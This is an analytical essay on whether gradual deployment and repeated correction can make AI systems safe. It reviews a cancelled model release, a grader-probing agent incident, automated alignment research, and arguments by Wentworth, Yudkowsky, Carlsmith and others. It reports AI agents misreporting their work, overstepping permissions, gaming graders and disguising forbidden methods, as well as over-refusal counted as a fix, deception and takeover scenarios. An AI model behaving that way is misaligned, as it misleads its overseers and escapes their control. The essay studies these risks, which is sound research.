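Testing before release can also work as intended. OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it in September. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, summarises a Wall Street Journal account based partly on an interview with the company's head of safety systems. The model had become less lazy, but it was worse at telling users truthfully what it had done and at asking permission before continuing with tasks. It sometimes went ahead using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

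OpenAI found these faults without any member of the public having to suffer from them. The company could compare the new model with its predecessor, which makes a decline easier to see than a fault in something entirely new. Earlier failures may also have helped, since the long-running model's behaviour had shown how an agent can overstep its permissions. The new model's safety got worse even though its version number suggested a small step, so developers cannot assume that a minor update needs only minor testing.

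### How reliable the accounts are

Most of what is known about these cases comes from the companies involved. Outsiders could check some of the companies' claims about GPT-2 and GPT-4o, since anyone can still download GPT-2 and millions of people saw GPT-4o's flattery. Nobody outside OpenAI could examine the long-running model in the same way.

Outsiders investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face examined the attack on its own systems, and OpenAI engaged advisers, including CrowdStrike, to check its key findings. METR published an independent account of the agents' behaviour, but its access was limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' work. To read the records, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they could study. The scope excluded OpenAI's response to the early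 warnings, its plans to prevent another incident, and verification of its own report. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the text, although METR says that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed except where noted.

METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. Its researchers write that they knew a critical investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. Their investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but not independent support for the claim that OpenAI has fixed the causes.

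The two accounts also differ about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as trying to find or steal solutions to the test, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to understand the grader. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop agents that already have them and are looking for a way to get credit for them.

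METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a related reform in 2021, a neutral board to choose who gets early access during a staged release. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. OpenAI's partners in the GPT-2 release, for instance, needed the company's approval before publishing, although it could refuse only on safety grounds.

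Even honest accounts would not show how often gradual release works, because the public hears about some outcomes much more than others. Small trials that find minor faults rarely make the news, and unnoticed faults never do. Hugging Face published its account before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved, so OpenAI did not choose when this incident became public, but it did choose to describe the trial of its long-running model, which had ended well.

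There is no comparison group either, just as there was none for driverless cars. Nobody knows whether a few more months of testing would have revealed the long-running model's behaviour without employees using it. OpenAI's releases can't serve as comparison groups for one another, because the models, the users and the company's methods all changed between them.

These weaknesses affect some claims more than others. OpenAI's admissions that its tests missed sycophancy and that its staff let a dangerous test continue are fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent embarrassing failures. Its claims that the new safeguards work are less credible, because they serve its own interests and so far rest on a few weeks of use, a small set of replayed sessions and estimates made after the event.

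## Does correcting visible faults also remove hidden ones?

When a developer corrects a fault in an AI system, she may remove its cause, and with it related faults that nobody has noticed. Or she may only teach the system to avoid faults that people notice, so that complaints stop while the danger remains. Repeated correction makes a system safer in the long run only if it mostly removes causes.

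### How correction can hide problems

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that correcting visible faults often leaves hidden ones in place. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he argues that trial and error works in most technical fields because people can see what went wrong. He concludes that an AI catastrophe would probably come from a problem they could not see.

He imagines a software executive who is worried about bugs. She pays developers a bonus for reducing the number of error messages on her dashboard and docks their pay for increasing it. The developers respond by writing software that fails silently. Customers have as much trouble as before, but the executive no longer hears about it.

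Wentworth believes reinforcement learning has the same flaw when the reward depends on people's ratings. It corrects some problems, but it also rewards any behaviour whose faults the raters overlook. In one case, a network controlling a robotic hand learned to hold the hand in front of a ball, which looked to the human observer like a grasp. If raters keep making the same mistake, training favours whatever exploits it, even if the system is weak and nobody intends any deception.

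One objection is that companies often reward staff for hiding problems, and humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that disasters often reveal such problems, and that people survived those disasters because twentieth-century technology made it hard to kill everyone.

Trial and error also fails when nobody knows what to look for. Suppose an AI model designs a cheap fusion generator for home use. The generator works and the plans spread, but nobody thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, whose harm no short laboratory test could have revealed. Asking an AI model for warnings may not help either. If a medieval lord watched an enemy make gunpowder, and one adviser predicted an explosion while another called the procedure a magic ritual, the lord would know too little to judge who was right.

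Some goals are also hard to measure. Wentworth quotes an example from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. A campaigner can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the outcome is soon known, but not how to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants.

The dashboard example depends on the executive using one number both to reward her developers and to find out how well the software works. If she also interviewed randomly chosen customers, and kept the results out of the bonus scheme, she would learn about the silent failures.

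### A matter of degree

One commenter on the essay objected that Wentworth treats trial and error as either working or failing. Training on feedback fixes some problems and hides others, so it could make the difference between failure and success.

Suppose a system has 100 faults, of which users can see 80. Training removes 60 of those 80 and hides the other 20. The system now has 40 hidden faults, twice as many as before, and no visible ones. If each visible fault does one unit of harm and each hidden fault does h units, total harm goes from 80 + 20h to 40h, so training reduces it if h is less than 4. That may well be true of a chatbot that suggests recipes, but is much less likely for an agent that controls a company's payments.

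Wentworth answered that companies already correct the faults customers notice, because doing so is profitable. Extra research on such methods would matter only if these corrections fell slightly short of what safety requires, which he considers unlikely. He thinks that relying on trial and error to align highly capable AI will almost certainly fail. The commenter found this confidence unjustified and added that Christiano considers the problem far less serious than Wentworth does.

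This part of the dispute is mainly about which research is worth doing. A developer deciding whether to correct a product only needs to know whether correction does more good than harm. The commenter has the better argument on that question, provided no hidden fault is catastrophic.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers a fairly powerful AI that its developers have trained to be corrigible, meaning it accepts correction and shutdown. The essay estimates that very careful engineers have about an 11 per cent chance of making it fully corrigible by trial and error. This is the product of a 75 per cent chance of surviving sudden jumps in capability, a 50 per cent chance of surviving deception, and a 30 per cent chance of surviving confusion about the goal. If these dangers tend to occur together, the chance of surviving all three is higher.

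Wentworth objected that training selects only for outputs, so a model could learn to claim to have searched its own mind for problems when it hadn't. The essay's author replied by comparing the problem to teaching algebra. A student who gives the right answers may be cheating or reading the teacher's face, but the teacher can get more evidence of understanding by setting harder questions and leaving the room. Wentworth answered that people who use an easy measurement as evidence of something hard to measure usually misunderstand how the two are related, and would do better to ignore the measurement.

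Wentworth's advice is too sweeping, because a developer can check a measurement whenever the truth later becomes known, as OpenAI did when it compared its forecasts of misbehaviour with the actual rates. The advice is more persuasive for a model's motives, which researchers can so far observe only crudely.

### Changing the goal as problems appear

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show when repeated correction can work. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine a goal that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point the machine can improve one attribute only by sacrificing another.

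One example is a system that recommends content. In a version with two attributes, r is advertising revenue and w is the well-being of users, and neither can fall below zero. The person values both equally, so utility is r + w. Users have limited attention, represented by the constraint r² + w² ≤ 100. The designers can measure revenue easily but not well-being, so they tell the machine to maximise revenue.

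| Revenue | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first the machine does some good. Raising revenue from 2 to 3 lowers well-being by only 0.26, but raising it from 8 to 9 lowers well-being by 1.64. The machine continues until well-being reaches zero, leaving the person worse off than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens in a wide range of cases. Their proof assumes that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising a fixed, incomplete goal eventually brings utility below any given level.

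The result changes if the person checks on the machine regularly and updates its goal. At each check, she works out which attribute would add the most utility for the attention it uses, and tells the machine to improve that one. In the example, that attribute is always the lower of the two. She therefore lets the machine raise revenue until both attributes are about 7.1, then switches it off.

She has to check often enough. If revenue rises by 1 between checks, it may go from 7 to 8 before she notices, which lowers her utility by only 0.14. If it rises by 3, it may go from 7 to 10, and her utility drops from 14.1 to 10.

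The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The person must know how much each attribute matters to her and be able to see its current level. The machine must not prevent her from changing its goal, and it must not waste resources. A wasteful machine might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue. If she cannot rule this out, she can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching the machine off at once.

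The executive in Wentworth's example cannot see silent failures, so she never learns that she should change the bonus scheme. In the model, by contrast, the person can see well-being fall even though it is missing from the machine's goal. Updating the goal can correct an incomplete instruction only if someone can observe what the instruction left out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a machine that leaves every attribute outside its goal unchanged. Combining this design with regular updates leads to the best possible outcome. They acknowledge that such a machine would be hard to build, because the list of things to leave alone is long and largely unknown.

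An agent may fail even when the goal it is given is nearly correct. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can either pursue its real goal or stay at an intermediate stage on the way there. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100, but the agent must then wait about 1,000 steps for another chance, so it averages 0.1 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the agent 5 for each step at the intermediate stage, it earns 50 times as much by staying there and never reaches the goal.

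### Do fixes carry over to new situations?

OpenAI built tests from the failures of its long-running model, and it reports that improving the model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in real use. The argument for gradual deployment needs this kind of evidence, but OpenAI gives no figures. It also added monitoring before it restored access, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from changes to the model.

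In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception, invented facts and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. The agents proposed training methods and tried each one on a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes.

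For each failure, the agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five tests. The score was a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. With two tests, for example, a method that closed 40 per cent of the gap to a perfect result on both would score 40 per cent, while one that closed 80 per cent of the gap on one test and none on the other would score zero.

For each failure, the researchers hid one more test from the agents. In all ten cases, the agents' top-ranked method outperformed the untrained model on this hidden test. The researchers then ran audits in which another AI model held conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The best methods reduced the targeted failure in almost all audits, including on models up to 4.7 times as large.

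Fixes developed against a single test did not carry over to other tests. When one team of agents worked on hidden instructions with only one test, its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that test. It closed only 2 per cent of the gap on a second test, and widened the gap by 12 per cent on a third. Three teams working on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, each improved on their own test, but the average change on the tests they had not seen was close to zero.

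Some methods did well on a jailbreak test by making the model refuse harmless requests too. On one test, methods that the researchers rejected for this reason closed 80 per cent of the gap, compared with 29 per cent for those they accepted. A developer who builds a fix from a few similar incidents could mistake this kind of over-refusal for success, because a model that refuses nearly everything will rarely repeat those incidents.

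Chen and colleagues also checked how well the agents' rankings predicted the audit results. For two of the failures, they audited four methods from different places in the ranking. Lower scores are safer.

| Method | Audit score for deception | Audit score for hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Better than about 10% of methods | 7.0 | 5.6 |
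| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| The winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Moving up to the middle of the ranking brought nearly all the benefit. The lowest-ranked method against deception improved results on every test the agents could work on, but it made the model more deceptive in the audit. Four methods per failure are too few to establish a general pattern, but the results show that a model can improve on visible tests without behaving better elsewhere.

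A trial on a much larger model is weaker evidence. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 training examples. The corrected model scored 65 per cent on an audit, close to the released model's 72 per cent. But the agent was optimising for that same audit, so the trial does not show that the fix carried over beyond it.

The agents sometimes cheated to raise their scores, and Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of 1,601 methods for this reason. In most cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky result, but some agents imitated the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan.

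All ten failures were already well known and had public tests, so the study provides little evidence about faults that nobody has described. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Other work describes corrections that left the fault in place but made it harder to find. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three ways of correcting models that misbehave broadly after unsafe training. The corrected models behaved well on standard tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have thought the problem solved. But the models still misbehaved in certain situations, mainly ones that resembled the original training. The corrections did reduce misbehaviour overall, which supports the commenter's view that a method can partly fix and partly hide a problem.

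People can also misjudge the research behind a correction. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that AI systems doing safety research may produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems detect, even if none of the systems intends sabotage. This would be worse than an obvious failure, because the developer would go ahead believing the problem was solved. Bowkis and colleagues expect such undetected errors mainly where success is hard to judge, whereas the agents in Chen and colleagues' study had tests to measure their progress.

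### Retraining on a system's own use

Developers often want to improve the next version of a system with records of real use, but these records depend on what the current version does. For example, people whom a chatbot serves badly tend to stop using it. Suppose 10 per cent of its users write in Welsh, and half of the remaining Welsh speakers leave after each new version while everyone else stays. After three versions, Welsh speakers make up 1.4 per cent of users. If the developer retrains the model on a random sample of conversations each time, the training data will contain less and less Welsh, and the chatbot may serve these users even worse.

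User ratings can also distort the training data. Suppose 90 per cent of a chatbot's answers are right, 8 per cent are obviously wrong and 2 per cent are wrong but convincing. Users reject every obvious error. They also reject a tenth of the right answers because they don't like them. The developer trains each new version to reproduce the mix of answers that users accepted from the previous one.

| Rounds of retraining | Wrong answers | Answers that users reject |
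|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 17% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 9.4% |
| 16 | 10.7% | 8.9% |

The first round brings a large, real improvement. After that, the rejection rate keeps falling slightly, but convincing errors slowly replace right answers. By the sixteenth round, the chatbot makes more errors than it did at the start, although users reject only about half as many answers. The developer could prevent this by checking the accuracy of a sample of accepted answers before using them.

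A model's own answers can still be good training material. Chen and colleagues' agents used answers from the model they were correcting in about 74 per cent of the methods they proposed. To reduce deception, one agent asked the model factual questions, then trained it to give the same answers when the user claimed something false. The agent added matching examples in which the user's claim was true, so that the model would not simply learn to contradict people.

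But imitating such answers alone achieved little. In an experiment on sycophancy, agents limited to plain imitation as a training method closed at most 4.5 per cent of the gap, though they could use any permitted data, including the model's own answers. Agents that could also compare the model with a frozen copy of itself during training closed 18.7 per cent, and agents free to choose any training method closed 26.4 per cent. The experiment covered one failure in one small model, and the agents chose the prompts. It is therefore evidence about training on a model's own output, but not about the effects of user ratings or of users leaving.

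Chen and colleagues also cite research showing that consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way to different versions of a request, can reinforce bad tendencies the model already has.

### Telling repair from concealment

Complaints may fall because a correction removed a fault or because it only hid it. To find out which, a developer can set some incidents aside before she starts the repair and use them only to test the result. Randomly chosen incidents may be too easy a test if many are nearly identical to the ones used in the repair. Setting aside a whole type of incident is better. For example, she could correct flattery about business plans and then test for flattery about medical decisions. The results on conditional misalignment suggest that she should also test situations like the ones in which the system learned the fault.

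A developer must not use the same incidents both to choose between repairs and to test the chosen one. Chen and colleagues used their hidden tests to choose which methods to audit, so they treated the audits as the real test of those methods. A small set of incidents is also weak evidence. If a system passes 20 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate in such situations could still be as high as 14 per cent.

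Two teams can estimate how many faults remain by searching the same records without seeing each other's results. Suppose team A finds 40 faults and team B finds 30, of which 20 are the same. Team B found half of team A's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of 60. Together the teams found 50, so about 10 remain. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same faults, so they should use different methods. For example, one could read an agent's reports while the other examines what the agent actually did. Even then, both may miss a danger that nobody yet understands.

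The developer can also compare users' reports with a failure rate that is not used in training. Suppose reviewers find 100 faults in a random sample of conversations before a correction, and users had reported 50 of them. After the correction, users report 10 faults in a sample of the same size. If reviewers find 20 faults in that sample, users still report half of them, and the correction has removed most of the faults. If reviewers find 80, users report only one in eight, and the correction has mostly made the faults harder to notice. The developer should repeat this comparison after each major update, because later training can bring back old faults.

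## Can trial and error work when one error could be final?

A developer can check whether a repair worked only if she survives the failure that prompted it. If one failure could be ruinous, she has to avoid ruin in every trial, and her chances of doing so depend on how quickly the risk falls from one trial to the next.

### The arithmetic of ruin

If each trial carries a 1 per cent risk of ruin and people learn nothing along the way, the chance of surviving 100 trials is

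0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If every trial carries a 1 per cent risk of ruin, ruin becomes more likely than survival by the 69th trial. But if people learn enough from each trial to halve the risk of the next, the risks are 1 per cent, 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and so on. These add up to 2 per cent, so the total chance of ruin stays just below that however many trials follow.

Slower learning may not be enough to prevent ruin. Suppose the first trial carries a 1 per cent risk of ruin, the second half that risk, the third a third, and so on. The chance of ruin is then about 5 per cent after 100 trials and 13 per cent after a million, and it keeps rising towards certainty unless people reduce the risk faster or stop after a limited number of trials.

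With AI, the danger may also grow as systems become more capable. Suppose the first generation of a system carries a 1 per cent risk of ruin. Suppose also that lessons from each generation halve the risk of the next, but the next generation's greater capability multiplies it.

| Capability multiplies the risk by | Learning multiplies the risk by | Chance of ruin within ten generations |
|---|---|---|
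| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 9.6% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 73% |

Repeated trials therefore stay fairly safe only if learning lowers the risk faster than growing capability raises it.

A developer who has survived the first four generations can hardly tell which row applies, because the chance of surviving them is 98 per cent in the top row and 92 per cent in the bottom one. Better evidence has to come from smaller failures that share a cause with the fatal one, or from understanding how the system works.

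### Local harm and systemic ruin

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that trial and error cannot work for dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple its future, because nobody gets to learn from the error. He argued that these dangers require foresight and a willingness to pay for prevention before the first disaster. He added that human attitudes to risk had grown out of dangers that struck many times and that humanity survived, such as epidemics, wars and industrial accidents.

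Bostrom is right about the fatal error itself, but people may still learn from lesser ones. A danger that allows no second chance may also be too unlikely to matter. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, gives the example of sipping bottled water. If the water contains a deadly poison, the drinker will learn nothing from her mistake, but she drinks anyway because bottled water is almost never poisoned.

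In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Taleb and four co-authors try to separate dangers that call for prevention from those that people can handle by experience. They distinguish local harm, which stays near its source and leaves others able to recover, from systemic harm, which can spread through a connected system and end in irreversible ruin. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm. Where an action might cause systemic ruin, they put the burden of proof on those who propose it and do not accept a lack of evidence of harm as proof of safety.

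This is why Taleb's praise of tinkering does not extend to such cases. Tinkering works well when each failure does little harm and a success can bring a large gain. Suppose a project usually makes a good profit but has a 1 per cent chance of bankrupting the firm that tries it. If 1,000 firms each try it once, about ten go bankrupt, and the others can study what went wrong. But a single firm that tries it 1,000 times will almost certainly go bankrupt, even if the average profit is high. Humanity is in the position of the single firm, because there is no one else to learn from its failure.

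The precautionary principle is hard to apply. Taleb and his co-authors treat nuclear power on a modest scale as a local danger and genetically modified crops as a systemic one, since the plants can spread and nobody can recall them. Many plant scientists disagree about the crops. The principle would also forbid almost everything if any conceivable path to ruin were enough to rule out an activity. Taleb and his co-authors reply that most activities cannot cause systemic ruin because their harm cannot spread.

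That reply works for robotaxis, but it doesn't settle the question for AI agents that can copy themselves or act on many computers at once, because the dispute about those agents is largely about how far the harm they cause could spread.

### One attempt

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) applies this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He assumes that at some point there will be enough superintelligence to kill everyone if something goes badly wrong. Until then, developers can experiment only on systems too weak to do that. Any method for surviving the powerful systems therefore has to come from experience with weak ones and work the first time under the new conditions.

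Yudkowsky supports this with three historical examples. One is NASA's Viking 1 lander, which had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its engineers had designed it to receive new software by radio so that they could fix later problems. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky takes this to show that a means of repair does not make a remote system accessible, because a fault may disable the means of repair.

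Something similar happened on earth in the CrowdStrike crash, but technicians could walk up to those computers and repair them.

The second example is the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, built up in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had test chambers on the ground, experience from earlier probes and an excellent grasp of the physics. Yudkowsky thinks all of this helped, but no test had reproduced 11 months of leakage in zero gravity.

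The third is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 to prevent a sudden German attack. French commanders left gaps where they thought the ground would slow an invader. They expected an army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans crossed faster than that, and France fell within weeks, with no chance to extend the line.

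Yudkowsky uses the German invasion of France to counter the argument that AI will improve gradually enough for people to adapt. The invasion was gradual in that one battalion crossed after another, but France could not rebuild its defences between the first battalion and the second. Gradual progress in AI likewise helps only if people can correct problems faster than the AI improves.

A commenter on the essay described all three cases as races between a system going off course and the people trying to correct it. Viking lost its only channel for correction. The Mars Observer had no sensor that could detect the leak. France misjudged the speed of both the attack and its own response.

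The examples show that having only one attempt is dangerous, but not how dangerous. Viking 1 was also NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and it succeeded. Another commenter noted that Germany, too, had only one attempt at its invasion, and it won. A third commenter, citing military historians, objected that the Maginot Line had done its job by pushing most of the fighting into Belgium, where the French army then lost. This objection weakens the Maginot Line as an example of bad design, but France still had no chance to revise its overall plan.

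Yudkowsky attributes the successes to good engineers attempting only what their science strongly implies will work. An aerospace engineer can put a probe on Mars because physicists know how each part should behave. She would refuse to apply the same methods to a contagious virus that reverses ageing, because nobody has a good enough theory of what such a virus would look like. He thinks people understand AI models even less well than they understand ageing, so developers who tested carefully would mainly learn that they should not build superintelligence yet.

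### How much carries over

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but accuses Yudkowsky of often treating this as if it meant they could learn nothing beforehand. Christiano agrees that solving a scientific problem without experiments or failures would be extremely hard, but expects developers to get plenty of useful feedback from both before that try.

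Carlsmith draws the same distinction. For example, a developer might catch an AI trying to take over, stop it and study what happened. He also points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time by practising where less is at stake, as they did before the moon landing. The serious worry, he writes, is that low-stakes practice with AI may not resemble the critical case closely enough.

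The attack on Hugging Face was a failure that people could survive and study. But OpenAI had let the test continue despite weeks of warnings, so early warnings do not guarantee that people will learn from them in time.

Yudkowsky answers that he never denied people could learn from weaker systems, but he questions whether they can learn enough. NASA learned a great deal from earlier probes, which may have kept the Mars Observer from failing much sooner, but it still failed. In his earlier essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), he points out that for the first decades of neural networks, most researchers used a complicated function that worked badly in networks with many layers. A much simpler one worked better but took decades to become popular. He writes that with 100 years and unlimited retries, people might find equally simple solutions to alignment, but he fears they will face superintelligence with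 the first methods they think of.

He expects little to carry over, mainly because AI systems can take their own situation into account. Lending a man ten dollars doesn't show whether he can be trusted with a billion, because he can work out which sum is worth stealing. Similarly, an AI that reasons correctly will know when it is too weak to win. Space probes don't pose this problem, because a valve doesn't work better when someone is testing it. GPT-5.2's ability to tell tests from real use is a concrete example of part of this worry, but recognising a test is very different from hiding a plan.

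Several commenters thought the dispute had become quantitative. They agreed that there will be a critical attempt and that earlier work will help, but disagreed about how much it will help. The essay's analogies show that experience can fall short, and its examples of changed conditions are plausible, but they don't provide a way to estimate how much of what developers learn from weak AI systems will hold for strong ones.

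Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggested in the discussion that being a "first" attempt is a matter of degree. Launching a rocket into orbit before anyone has left the atmosphere is very much a first attempt, while sending new astronauts to a space station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip hardly counts as one.

Experience with small satellites carried over well when the new satellite resembled the old ones. A former aerospace engineer in the same discussion wrote that until about 2009, roughly half of all CubeSats, cheap satellites built from standard parts, were dead on arrival or failed within days. The figure later fell to about 20 per cent. The engineer attributed most of the improvement to companies that flew many copies of one design and to builders who bought parts that had already worked in space.

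Small steps by themselves give no such assurance. Another commenter imagined people who fear that a nuclear bomb of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere. They could test a bomb a tenth as large, then one a fifth as large, and still know very little about the full-sized one. They need a reason to expect the small explosion to reveal the danger of the large one. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists relied on calculation to assess this danger. An AI developer who expands a release gradually needs a comparable reason to think that the fatal failure would first appear in a milder form. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* mentions two familiar ways it might not: a sudden jump in capability, or a system that behaves well in order to deceive.

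Kokotajlo also tried to put numbers on the danger. If one such attempt and ordinary overconfidence were the only problems, he would give people about a two in three chance of success. But he expects several critical attempts, because each generation of AI will help build the next. With two independent attempts at those odds, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (2/3)² = 5/9

or 56 per cent. After adding poor scientific understanding, secrecy and commercial pressure, he puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90 per cent if companies race ahead on their current plans. He says he has no good method for this, and the figures are best read as a statement of how worried he is. But the calculation does show why one success would not be the end of the matter.

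He describes two ways to improve the odds. Developers can run realistic tests of situations close to the critical one, so that the critical situation is not really the first attempt. They can also add monitoring and other layers of protection so that a failure is no longer fatal. Gradual deployment can contribute to both, provided its stages come to resemble the dangerous situation before the danger arrives.

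### Does there have to be a critical attempt?

Some threats of extinction allow more than one attempt to prevent them. If astronomers see an asteroid coming years ahead, people may have time to send one mission, learn from its failure and send another before the asteroid hits. A powerful AI is different because switching it on may remove people's ability to try again.

Carlsmith therefore asks when AI systems would first be able to kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He describes four situations:

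- One AI agent could do it alone.
- Several agents could do it by coordinating.
- Several agents could do it without coordinating, if they all sought power within a short period.
- The same could happen over a long period.

He thinks people may be able to prevent the first situation by keeping power widely spread and improving defences, so that no single system could overcome everyone else. The second is harder to avoid because stopping a superintelligent hacker may require other superintelligent systems, which might be able to join forces. Restricting communication between them could help for a while, but the Hugging Face attack, in which agents got around their separation, suggests this may be hard.

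Trial and error works best in the fourth situation. If two agents escape six months apart, people may regain control from the first before the second gets started. If they escape within days of each other, perhaps because a war gives both an opportunity or the first escape creates one for the second, people may have no time to learn anything from the first.

Yudkowsky has two objections to the idea that AI systems could keep one another in check. He expects superintelligent systems to negotiate a settlement among themselves, and sees no reason why it should include people. He also argues that if the arrangement fails, nobody gets to try another. Such a plan would still have to work the first time, he says, just as an aeroplane still has weight when its wings hold it up.

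The second answer is correct, but it shows only that a plan for avoiding ruin could fail just once, not that it is likely to fail. A fatal bottle of water would also leave no second chance, but that doesn't make bottled water dangerous. To show that failure is likely, he needs the first answer, which is a prediction about systems that don't yet exist.

### Help from earlier systems

Many optimists hope that moderately capable AI will help people control its successors. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, a later essay by Carlsmith, belongs to a series that gives automated alignment research a central role. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a related strategy for early AI systems of roughly human ability. It compares their developers to a child bowling, who will almost certainly miss the pins unless bumpers block the gutters. Developers who cannot be sure of building an aligned model may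 still be able to detect and correct a misaligned one, so the essay makes testing such safeguards a top priority.

Yudkowsky mocks the idea of help from earlier AI but does not refute it. He imagines a French official who proposes to kidnap a German child, raise him to answer questions, and ask him how to defeat Germany once he is old enough to know but too young to think of lying. Yudkowsky writes that the difficulties would need a separate essay. This leaves a large gap in his argument, because the people he is criticising base much of their optimism on help from earlier AI.

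In the discussion he partly conceded the point, writing that an AI above some level of ability could easily align its successor. He would count it as a victory if a large group of very able AI systems could stabilise the world and were wise enough to notice when they could not make the next system safe. He doubts that the first systems at the level of human geniuses would be that wise, since human geniuses often judge ideas badly.

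A commenter who had hoped for a fuller answer suggested several objections that Yudkowsky might have raised. AI systems may speed up capability research more than alignment research, so developers would have to hold back deliberately. It may take a system that is already aligned and extremely capable to solve the problem. Useful results may also come only after the systems that produce them have become too powerful to stop.

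None of these objections is decisive, and the evidence on earlier systems is mixed. Chen and colleagues' agents reduced known failures, but they were guided by tests, and nobody has a comparable test for whether a system would stay loyal once it could take over. Commercial pressure could also lead companies to ignore good advice. Kokotajlo reports that in several war games at the AI Futures Project, AI systems warned that they could not reliably align the next models, and the players running the companies overruled them because rivals would not wait. These were role-playing exercises, so they show what the players found believable, not what real executives would do.

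An AI that wanted to take over might have few chances. If its first attempt failed and people noticed, they could switch it off and look for others like it. But a failed attempt could go unnoticed, or be so clumsy that people stopped taking the danger seriously, and later systems might then learn more from the failure than people did.

### Safety measures that postpone failure

The argument so far has assumed that a later failure is no worse than an earlier one. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, question this with the story of a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks a bystander for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling, so it would be kinder to refuse than to risk turning a few broken bones into a fatal accident.

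They apply this to AI in an argument with four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen. They suggest counting an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

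This argument would imply that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is very hard to believe. They don't extend the argument to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous later.

A safety measure can increase the average damage from a first failure by delaying it. Suppose a failure in the first year would do one unit of damage, and a failure in each later year would do 20 per cent more than in the year before. If the chance of failure is 50 per cent a year, the first failure does 1.25 units of damage on average. If a safety measure cuts that chance to 25 per cent, the average rises to 2.5 units, because the first failure tends to come later, when it does more damage.

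The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose that after five years people find a way to make such systems safe. A safety measure that cuts the yearly chance of failure from 50 to 25 per cent then reduces the expected damage slightly, from 1.15 units to 1.02. One that cuts the yearly chance to 5 per cent reduces the expected damage to 0.33. The case against safety measures therefore depends heavily on the first premise, that failure will eventually happen whatever people do.

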